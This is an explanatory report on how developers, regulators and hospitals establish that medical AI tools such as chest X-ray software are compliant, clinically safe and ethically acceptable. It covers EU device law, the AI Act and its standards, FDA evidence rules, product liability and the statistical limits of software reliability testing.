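# Evidence for the regulatory compliance, clinical safety and ethical acceptability of AI systems

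## Three claims and the evidence each one needs

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read scans, predict which patients will deteriorate and draft clinical notes. Developers have to justify the use of these systems in patient care to regulators, hospitals to their boards, and regulators to the public. They may offer design records, an auditor's certificate, accuracy figures from old scans, a clinical trial or the minutes of an ethics committee. Each of these can serve as evidence for a claim, meaning a statement about the system such as "this tool is safe for its intended purpose".

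Most disputes about AI systems concern three claims: that the system complies with the law, that it is clinically safe, and that using it is ethically acceptable. Words like "approved" and "trustworthy" make these claims easy to confuse, but different people judge each one, using different evidence. Most examples here come from medicine because its evidence is the most developed.

### What each claim asserts

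A product is compliant if it meets the requirements of a legal text, and an authority or a court decides whether it does. For medical software in the EU, the main text is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Article 5 allows a company to sell a device only if the device complies with the regulation when properly installed and used as intended. If legislators change the text, a compliance claim can become false even though the software has not changed.

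Clinical safety is an empirical claim about what happens to patients, and it allows for some harm. The EU regulation defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's rule on safety and effectiveness, in the edition that the FDA (2012) applied, a device is safe when its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, given adequate directions and warnings. A safety claim therefore includes a claim about benefit, and a tool that does not benefit patients cannot justify even a small risk.

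Showing that an AI system is ethically acceptable requires both facts and a value judgement. Safety assessments also involve values, because they weigh benefit against risk (how many unnecessary CT scans is one earlier cancer diagnosis worth?). But device law assigns this weighing to manufacturers and regulators and mostly limits it to effects on health. An ethical judgement also depends on who bears the harm, whether patients agreed to it, and whether the people who benefit are the same people who are harmed.

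The claims also overlap in EU law, which makes a clinical evaluation part of the proof of conformity. A compliant manufacturer must therefore have presented some evidence of safety. But a product can meet the legal standard of proof and still perform worse than expected afterwards.

### Where the claims come apart

Chest X-ray software is an example of lawful products with no proven benefit. NICE, the body that advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and tests to use, reviewed 14 such products for suspected lung cancer in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays* (2023). All 14 were class 2a or 2b medical devices, the middle two of four risk classes. The committee found no evidence for ten of them. It found no study of any of the 14 that measured how accurate clinicians are when using the software in people referred for an X-ray by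 a general practitioner (GP), the group under review. NICE recommended more research and allowed hospitals already using the software to continue only under evaluation.

A large trial later tested one listed product, which AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* identifies as qXR version 4.0. It had CE approval, the European mark of conformity, and had shown high accuracy in earlier tests, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, a companion study. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly switched the software's prioritising function on or off by day across five NHS trusts and analysed 93,326 X-rays. With prioritisation on, the median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median wait for a CT scan was 53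 days either way. The median time to lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The trial showed no benefit from prioritisation, which is only one use of the software. It also did not show that prioritisation harmed anyone, so it would be wrong to call the result "unsafe". Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, attributed the lack of benefit to the rest of the hospital in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that ran the trial: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next."

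A tool can also work well and still break the law. The EU regulation lets a hospital build and use its own device under lighter rules, on several conditions, one of which is that it does not transfer the device to another legal entity. Suppose a hospital meets every condition, and a careful study shows that its home-made X-ray tool leads to earlier cancer diagnoses. The hospital then gives a copy to an independent hospital across town with the same scanners and similar patients. The exemption no longer applies, and the second hospital's use is unlawful, however well the tool performs, unless somebody takes the tool through conformity assessment, the ordinary procedure for showing before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. According to *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), most AI mental health tools are almost certainly medical devices, yet operate without any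 authorisation. Their legal status does not show whether they help their users.

For a tool that is lawful and safe on balance but ethically doubtful, NICE's committee supplied the raw material. Radiographers find it hard to get good X-rays of people with scoliosis (a curved spine) or morbid obesity, and software may reject poor images. Imagine a hospital where the readable images move up the queue and the rejected ones drop to the back. The average wait falls and total benefit exceeds total risk, yet people with scoliosis wait longer than they did before. Some would call that unacceptable whatever the average; others would accept it if the loss were small and the hospital gave those patients a separate route. A study can count the extra days, but the number of days that is too many has to come from somewhere else. (Discrimination law will catch some cases of this kind, though not all.)

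Even after regulators clear a device, outsiders often lack the facts needed for such a judgement. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched the FDA's public summaries of AI devices for evidence on fairness, such as results for separate groups of patients, and found it in 130 of 519 (25%). The share falls to about 12% if we include the 586 summaries they had already excluded because they contained nothing relevant to any of their six principles. A maker may have run such tests without reporting them in the summary, but outsiders cannot check.

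### From evidence to claim

The following sections use an invented example. A small company sells software that outlines areas on chest X-rays that might be lung cancer. A GP sends an adult with a persistent cough to hospital, where a radiographer takes the X-ray and the software analyses it. A radiologist then reads the image with any outlines on it, writes the report and decides whether to recommend a CT scan. If the software and the radiologist both miss a cancer, the patient learns of it later, perhaps too late for the best treatment. A false mark can lead to a healthy person having a scan and worrying for weeks.

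The company has run its tool on 4,000 archived X-rays, and the tool marked 92% of the cancers in them. From this result, the company claims that the tool finds most lung cancers in patients whom GPs refer. The claim also depends on the assumption that the archived images resemble those of GP patients. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, call this connecting step the "argument", a rule that links what is known to the claim under investigation. Writing the assumption down lets critics see what to check.

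A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the step between them. Suppose the archive came from emergency departments. NICE's committee pointed out that such patients may have more disease, and at a later stage, which makes abnormalities easier to see. The 92% would still be correct for those 4,000 images, but it would be weak evidence about GP patients. If the doctors who labelled the archive had missed some cancers, the 92% itself would be wrong. If a GP clinic tried the tool and it marked only 70% of cancers, that would count directly against the claim, regardless of the archive result.

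The company can answer a defeater by collecting better evidence or by making a smaller claim. "The tool marks most cancers in emergency patients" might be defensible where the broader claim is not. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says that every claim should specify the system's configuration, task and environment, and the assumptions under which the claim holds. The paper is a survey about robots, but its reasoning also applies here. An updated version of the X-ray software is a different configuration, so the old test result does not automatically apply to it.

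In device law, the intended purpose sets the limits of the claim. The EU regulation defines this as the use for which the maker intends the device, according to its label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. "Performance" means the device's ability to achieve that purpose, so the maker largely chooses the standard its device must meet. A company that says its device sorts X-rays by urgency has to show that it sorts them well, which it might do without any patient getting a diagnosis sooner. The regulation limits this freedom by forbidding makers to suggest uses beyond the purpose that the conformity assessment covered. For the invented tool, the stated purpose is to help radiologists and reporting radiographers find suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays of adults referred by GPs.

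Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks the product against its written specification. If the specification demands that the tool mark 90% of cancers in a fixed test set and process each image within a minute, an engineer can verify both in an afternoon. Validation checks whether a product that meets its specification serves its users and patients in the intended setting, and here the specification itself may turn out to be wrong. NICE's committee worried, for instance, that a clinician who has seen software call an image normal may be less likely to notice an abnormality. No test of the software alone would reveal that. (Machine-learning developers use "validation set" for data on which they tune a model during development, which is a different thing.)

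### Process, product and outcome evidence

Evidence also differs in what it describes. Process evidence, such as risk files, review minutes and quality procedures, records how a company built and managed a system. Product evidence, such as the 92% figure, measures the system itself. Outcome evidence measures what happens to people when clinicians use the system. Inferring patient benefit from process evidence requires the most assumptions: that careful work produced an accurate tool, that radiologists act well on its marks, and that the hospital has a CT slot free. In Woznitza and colleagues' trial, the tool had done well on accuracy, but a later assumption failed.

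Evidence about patient outcomes is scarce. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, traced public records for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and three to trials whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The search could have missed trials that the FDA's summaries did not link to, so the true number may be higher than three.

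Meanwhile, decisions are being made on other measures. Pulse's *Chest X-ray AI tool to be rolled out across NHS* reports that the British government has pledged £20 million to put chest X-ray AI in every NHS trust in England by 2029, and that half of trusts already have it. The early data behind the announcement concern reading time, which averaged four days with the tool, compared with eight days before for the most complex cases. These figures compare an average with the hardest cases. In the trial, reporting speed also improved but diagnosis did not, although the trial tested only prioritisation and the national programme also covers help with reading.

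### Who has to prove it, and how much

The manufacturer bears the burden of proof before a device is sold. The FDA's rule requires the manufacturer to ensure that valid scientific evidence exists and to provide it. Article 61 of the European Union's device regulation requires the manufacturer to specify and justify the level of clinical evidence. Missing evidence counts against the applicant, and the regulator does not have to show that the device is dangerous. This seems fair, since the company holds the data and the design and takes the profit, while patients can hardly test the product. Under the FDA's rule, isolated case reports and unsupported opinions cannot establish that a device is safe, but officials may use them to identify a device as questionable.

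Regulators require more evidence for devices that could do more harm. The EU sorts devices into four classes by intended purpose and inherent risk, and the class determines whether an independent assessor, called a notified body, must take part, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its proposal to revise the law. Manufacturers of implants and devices in the highest class must generally run a clinical investigation on human subjects, with exceptions such as modified versions of their own marketed devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* describes three routes to market in the United States. Premarket approval is the strictest and typically applies to devices that could cause substantial injury. De Novo review is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. The 510(k) route is for devices substantially equivalent to one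 already on the market.

Graver harms take more data to assess, partly because they must be rarer to be acceptable. People tolerate an unnecessary scan far more often than an avoidable death. If a harm occurs in a proportion *p* of uses, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to about 5% when *n* reaches 3/*p*. A company that wants to be 95% confident that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 100 uses therefore needs about 300 uses without it. For one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000, and somebody has to be watching closely enough to notice each case.

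Patients also lose out when they must wait years for a useful tool to be tested in a trial. The FDA's rule therefore lets the required evidence vary with the device, its conditions of use, its warnings and existing experience with it. In practice, the FDA can require quite little. A 510(k) applicant does not have to produce independent clinical evidence for every new device, and the older device that the new one resembles may never have had a rigorous clinical test either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 AI devices, 24% of which had no clinical performance study.

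### What the X-ray company holds

The invented company's evidence is fuller than that of many real ones. Each item supports a claim only if something else is also true.

| Evidence | Kind | Claim it might support | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file with risk analysis and design records | Process | The product complies with device law | The records match the software on sale |
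| Outside auditor's certificate for the company's quality procedures | Process | The company builds and corrects its products carefully | Staff follow the procedures when no auditor is present |
| 92% of cancers marked in 4,000 archived X-rays | Product | The tool finds most cancers in GP patients | The archive resembles GP patients |
| The same results split by sex, age and hospital | Product | The tool serves different groups about equally well | The groups are large enough, and they are the ones that matter |
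| Six-month study at one hospital, comparing waits for CT before and after installation | Outcome | Patients get their scans sooner | Nothing else at the hospital changed in those months |
| Customers' complaints and monthly error counts | Product and outcome | The tool still works after release | Staff notice errors and report them |
| Ethics committee's approval and interviews with 20 patients | Process | Using the tool is ethically acceptable | The committee heard from the people who stand to lose |

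The company has not run a randomised trial. In the review of 903 devices, only 2% of the investigations were randomised.

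## Technical files, standards and the legal presumption of conformity

Device law already requires the X-ray company to keep a technical file, and the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will require that file to contain more. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The heaviest duties apply to providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name.

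Some systems count as high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need outside assessment under one of the product laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Chest X-ray software in device class 2a or above is an example. Others count because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, scoring creditworthiness or triaging emergency patients. A provider may conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and treat it as exempt. The provider must still document that assessment and register the system, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026.

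### The records a provider has to make

Once the duties apply to medical devices, the X-ray company will need these records:

| Step | Record | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Risk file | Notified body |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Account of data sources, labelling, gaps and bias checks | Notified body |
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Technical file, kept for ten years | Notified body; authorities on request |
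| Logging (Articles 12 and 19) | Automatic records of events during use | Company and hospital; authorities on request |
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Written policies and procedures | Notified body |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Certificate | Notified body issues it |
| Declaration of conformity (Article 47) | Signed statement by the company | Authorities on request |
| CE mark (Article 48) | Mark with the notified body's number | Importers, distributors and buyers |
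| Registration (Article 49) | Entry in the EU device database; most Annex III systems go into a separate AI database | Authorities and the public |

The risk file starts with the harms that the company can foresee, both when radiologists use the tool as intended and when they misuse it in predictable ways. These would include a missed cancer, a false mark, and a radiologist looking less carefully because the software marked nothing. The company estimates each risk, chooses measures to reduce it and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also tests the tool against thresholds that it has set beforehand. The Act does not specify these thresholds, so the company could aim to mark 90% of cancers or 80%, and could keep that target unless an assessor or an authority objected.

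Data governance may be the most awkward step for this company. It has to record where its training and test images came from, who labelled them, and whether they suit the setting where hospitals will use the tool. If the 4,000 archived X-rays came from emergency departments, the company has to say so in the file, and an assessor can ask why they are good enough for patients referred by GPs. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, providers may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they have to record why.

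Annex IV sets the minimum contents of the technical file. The file opens with the intended purpose, the software version and the instructions for use. It then explains what the developers optimised the model for, which trade-offs they made, which pre-trained components they used and how a person can oversee the result. Test reports need dates and signatures. The company must state the tool's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom hospitals will use it, and explain why its performance metrics are appropriate. The company must also list the harmonised standards it applied or, if it applied none, describe in detail how it met the requirements by other means.

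All of this is process or product evidence. Annex IV does not require evidence on whether patients receive a diagnosis sooner. For the X-ray tool, any such evidence would come from the clinical evaluation under device law.

Small and medium-sized companies may supply the Annex IV material on a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. These companies may also scale their quality system to their size, but the amended Article 17 still requires the rigour and level of protection needed for compliance. This is sensible because a tool from a five-person company can miss as many cancers as one from a large company.

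Logs differ from the other records because the software produces them during use. The Act requires providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For the X-ray tool, a useful log would record which software version analysed each image and what marks it made. Six months may be too short, because a missed cancer can take longer than that to be found.

### When a company may assess itself

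Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. Under a procedure called internal control, the provider compares its quality system and technical file with the Act's requirements, signs the declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No outsider reads the file unless an authority later asks for it. The CE mark on such a system is therefore the provider's own statement that the system meets the requirements.

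The rule is stricter for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Their providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or specifications the Commission has written in their place. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system.

Manufacturers of Annex I products follow the conformity assessment procedure in their own product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards, and the AI Act keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI. Medical device law does not allow this for class IIa and above, so the X-ray company needs a notified body. If software falls under both annexes, as an emergency triage tool that is also a medical device might, the provider follows the product law's procedure.

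Notified bodies need a designation under the AI Act to assess AI systems. For 18 months after the July amendments took effect, bodies already designated under a product law can assess AI systems under certain conditions. That period ends in early 2028, some months before the duties for devices begin. A body that wants to assess AI devices after that will need the new designation by then, though it can submit a single application under both laws where the product law allows it.

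### What EN 18286 covers

The Act's requirements are general. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. Since 1985 the EU has put essential requirements into legislation and left the technical detail to standards. The Commission asks a standards organisation to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that meets a cited standard is presumed to conform with the requirements that the standard covers, as the European Commission restates in its request for the AI standards.

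The standard is voluntary, but a company that uses its own methods instead must persuade an assessor that they satisfy the article in question. With the presumption, a company has to show that it followed the standard, and anyone who disputes its compliance has to show that the product nevertheless falls short.

CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, adopted the first AI Act standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard applies to every sector and belongs to a wider set of standards (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026).

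EN 18286 corresponds to Article 17, which lists what a provider's quality system must contain, including test procedures, data management, incident reporting and a statement of who is accountable for what. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But a quality system deals with these subjects through an organisation's procedures, and whether good procedures lead to good tools is an empirical question. If the X-ray company follows EN 18286 to the letter, an authority will presume that it has a proper procedure for checking its data, but not that the 4,000 X-rays resemble those of GP patients, which is a matter for Article 10, or that marking 92% of cancers is accurate enough under Article 15.

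The companion standards are meant to fill these gaps, covering risk management, datasets and bias, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. None of them had been cited when EN 18286 was. Until they are, a company has to show directly that it complies with the articles they cover.

Many organisations already use ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an international standard for managing AI, but the European Commission decided that it could not satisfy Article 17. The Commission reported this in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It found fundamental differences in what the two texts mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm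 to people's health, safety and rights. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well and still neglect harm to people.

### Late standards and new dates

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products, but the standards were not ready. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Under the reviewers' checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, use reproducible tests, and set requirements for the product and its design rather than for a company's competence or resources. A quality management standard does not fit the last criterion well, but neither does Article 17 itself, which regulates the provider's organisation.

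The Commission could have written its own "common specifications", which also create a presumption of conformity. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved deficient. The legislators then postponed the duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, including medical devices.

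Missing standards were a large part of the official reason for the delay, but the recitals also cite the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. Providers could have complied without standards, but each would have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, at considerable cost, and assessors in different countries might have given different answers. Because of the delay, patients and job applicants go without the protections the Act promised them for at least another year.

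A grace period extends the delay for some products. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant duties start, it can keep selling that type and model without new certification until it makes a significant design change, which triggers the full duties. The X-ray company might therefore put off a worthwhile improvement to avoid the extra documentation, although device law would apply to both versions.

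### Why devices stayed under both laws

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. Products in Section A must meet the Act's requirements directly, as well as those of their own product law. For products in Section B, the Act applies mainly through sector law, to which legislators or the Commission add matching requirements. The July 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B because the Act's requirements might overlap with those of machinery law. The Commission had proposed the same move for medical devices in its December 2025 plan to revise device law, but the regulation left them in Section A.

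According to the recitals, both layers remain because the AI Act covers risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Device law is about whether a device is safe and performs as intended, and a manufacturer could satisfy it without closely examining, for example, how its training data under-represent some patients. The argument against two layers is that a careful device assessor would ask about accuracy and robustness anyway, so the manufacturer pays to answer the same questions twice.

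Legislators chose to keep both laws and reduce the duplication. A company can already integrate the AI Act's risk and quality procedures into those it runs under device law. The Commission must also specify, by 2 August 2027, which of the Act's duties may be limited because a product law gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. Until then, the X-ray company cannot know exactly which records it will need in 2028.

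### Private authors of legal evidence

Private organisations write the cited standards that help determine what counts as proof of compliance. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the public could not see who was taking part. The standards committee, JTC 21, does not publish its agendas, minutes or membership list, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended. Earlier that year, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had cited the code as a sign of commitment to transparency.

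The Commission's main defence is that turning legal requirements into testable specifications takes technical knowledge, much of it in industry. Companies are also the main users of the standards. Commission officials attend meetings as observers, review the drafts and can refuse to cite a standard. After citation, member states and the European Parliament can still object. Some participants represent other interests. Small Business Standards, which speaks for small companies, chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds.

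The Commission responded to the charge that large companies dominate the committee by citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of its experts. This is weak evidence, because "independents" could include consultants with industry clients and a headcount does not show who has the time to draft text. The Commission also acknowledged that it held no official statistics on the matter and that the committee's online platform did not show experts' employers, so outsiders cannot confirm or dismiss the complaint.

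The two sides also disagreed about the law. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the harmonised standards at issue because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect before citation, and that releasing them would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter published with *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to such working documents.

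Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still suggested that the Commission press the standards organisations to be more open. The Ombudsman published this suggestion two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

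The Commission's case for secrecy is weakest on affiliations, because a list of experts and their employers would not reveal any draft text or reduce the standards organisations' sales. Its case for relying on industry expertise is good for a standard on quality procedures but less convincing for one on bias, because someone has to decide how large a difference in error rates between groups is tolerable, and engineers have no special authority on that.

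### Why compliance does not settle liability

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if nobody was careless. This rule would apply, for example, if a patient sued because a certified tool missed a cancer. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the older rules continue to cover earlier ones.

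A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts treat compliance with safety rules as one factor among several. Compliance is a complete defence only if the legal requirements caused the defect, so this defence will rarely cover compliance with a voluntary standard such as EN 18286. But if a patient shows that an AI tool violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court presumes that the tool was defective.

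A single missed cancer would not prove a defect, since a tool that marks 92% of cancers misses eight in every 100. The patient might argue that the tool performs much worse on GP patients than its instructions suggested. Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as the technical file. The disclosure must be proportionate, and trade secrets must be protected. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, such as when software reports a blank image as a normal chest.

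Some claims will remain hard to prove even after disclosure because the software is complex. A patient who faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect, or its causal link to the injury, only has to show that it is likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In a missed cancer case, the main dispute may be over causation, specifically whether the radiologist would have acted on a mark and whether earlier treatment would have helped.

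The records that a company writes to prove compliance can therefore become evidence against it. If a risk file notes that the archive came from emergency departments and the company sells the product anyway, the file would be as relevant to the patient's lawyer as to the notified body. Keeping fewer records would not protect the company, because the directive's recitals treat a product that lacks legally required logging as one that breaks safety rules, and the AI Act's logging duty will apply to medical devices from August 2028.

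Patients can use these rules only through national law, which each member state must bring into line by 9 December 2026. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as the wording allows. The rules may also differ between countries that meet the deadline, because a state may abolish, for some kinds of product, the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale.

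## How far a good development process shows a good system

Most of the records that device law and the AI Act require describe how a company worked. Concluding from them that the software is good means assuming that careful work produces good software. Engineers argued over that assumption long before hospitals used AI, mainly because software for aircraft and nuclear plants must fail so rarely that no practical test could confirm the failure rate.

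### Why tests cannot rule out rare failures

The X-ray tool must attach its marks to the right patient's image. Suppose a programming error swaps two patients' marks when their images arrive within the same hundredth of a second. A colleague reading the code might find the error in an afternoon, whereas a tester could process thousands of images without triggering it. Similar faults have reached hospitals. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 691 devices cleared up to July 2023, describes recalls of software that lost scans or sent them to multiple patients.

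A test without failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. For a swap with probability *p* per image, the chance of a clean run of *n* independent images is again (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, statisticians rule out any *p* that would give such a run a chance of less than 5%. The limit is therefore the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

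By the rule of three, 3,000 clean trials let a tester say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A group of hospitals that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year could still have almost 100 swaps annually. A single failure in *n* trials raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Running the same 3,000 images twice does not count as 6,000 trials, and the swap cannot happen if the test computer receives one image at a time.

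*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), applies the same formula to software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A tester running one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years. Fixing faults during testing does not help enough, because the remaining faults are the ones that rarely cause failures. Extrapolating from one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimate that its developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

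Engineers have tried to get around this by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), is that some inputs are harder than others for every version.

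The same reasoning applies to a radiologist working with the X-ray tool. Suppose the tool misses 8% of cancers and the radiologist, reading alone, misses 20%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.6% of cancers. The true figure is probably higher, because some tumours, such as those hidden behind the heart, are hard for both to detect.

### What a good track record adds

If tests cannot provide enough confidence in a system, the company's development methods might. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, where success means that the product was as reliable as required. For an observer who started with no opinion about the method, the expected probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, so there is a one in twelve chance that the next product is less reliable than required.

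Even this is probably optimistic. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects. Most methods also lack a documented record of success, partly because it takes years of use to learn whether a product was extremely reliable. They conclude that evidence about the method alone supports "only modest claims". Their later research roadmap, *Software Reliability and Dependability*, still lists a more rigorous use of process evidence as a goal.

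A good process and a failure-free test together give more confidence than either alone, though less than one might hope. By Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, an observer who has no prior opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. Evidence of a careful process lets the observer start from a more favourable opinion. But if the requirement is a million hours and the test lasts only 1,000, nearly all the confidence has to come from that starting opinion.

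These arguments matter less for the X-ray tool's main job. A tool that misses eight cancers in 100 is far from extremely reliable, and testing it on a few hundred cancers from GP patients would measure its miss rate better than minutes of review meetings could. Process evidence matters more for rare faults that could do serious harm, such as the swapped marks or an error in software that sets radiation doses.

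Another answer is to avoid depending on extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred assessors from assuming that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, a hospital could have the software print the patient's name beside its marks, so the radiologist would have a chance to notice a swap.

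### Why the link is weaker for learned models

In hand-written software, a reviewer can trace a requirement, such as rejecting images without a patient number, to the lines of code that carry it out. A model trained to detect tumours contains no hand-written instruction that defines what a tumour looks like. Its developers choose the images, the type of model and the measure of error, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the model's numerical parameters to reduce that error. A reviewer can confirm that every step went to plan and still not know how the model will respond to an X-ray of someone with a pacemaker.

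A company's track record is also weaker evidence when the system is a learned model. If the company repeats the same procedure with training images from another hospital, it gets a model that behaves differently. The team, tools and paperwork can stay the same between versions while the data, which matters most, changes.

This objection applies only to the model, and much of an AI product is ordinary code that imports images, matches them to patients and displays the result. The FDA study included 113 recalls involving 40 devices, and 85 of the recalls were for software issues such as delays in starting hardware, wrong doses and lost scans. Code review and systematic testing can catch many such faults. Recalls are a poor guide to the model's own errors, though, because a cancer that the tool fails to mark looks like an ordinary miss and may not be reported as a malfunction.

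Records can also describe work that people did badly. The X-ray company's file may correctly state that two radiologists labelled each image but omit that they spent ten seconds on each. Some records are false, as at PIP, the French breast implant maker. And if an auditor or manager counts the risks a team has closed, staff can split one risk into five small ones and close them all without changing the software. For reasons like these, numbers taken from the development process are poor predictors. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the defect detection rate, because the available methods did not produce results that deserved confidence.

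### What companies publish

Outsiders seldom see a technical file, so researchers have mostly studied what companies and regulators make public. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, examined the 14 CE-marked radiology products in risk class 2b that they found on an independent product list. They checked each product's public documents for answers to 55 questions about topics such as training data, testing, consent and known limitations, giving one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the maximum, with a median of 29.1%. Only five products had any public information on where their training data came from, and none had any on how the company monitors for bias.

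One researcher did all the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each company's website, so a longer search might have found more. The scores also depended heavily on whether the company had published a scientific paper. Products with papers scored at least 22.7%, and those without scored at most 11.8%. As Fehr and colleagues note, a high score does not mean that the information is correct. A company that clearly describes a badly chosen set of training images would still get full marks for describing it.

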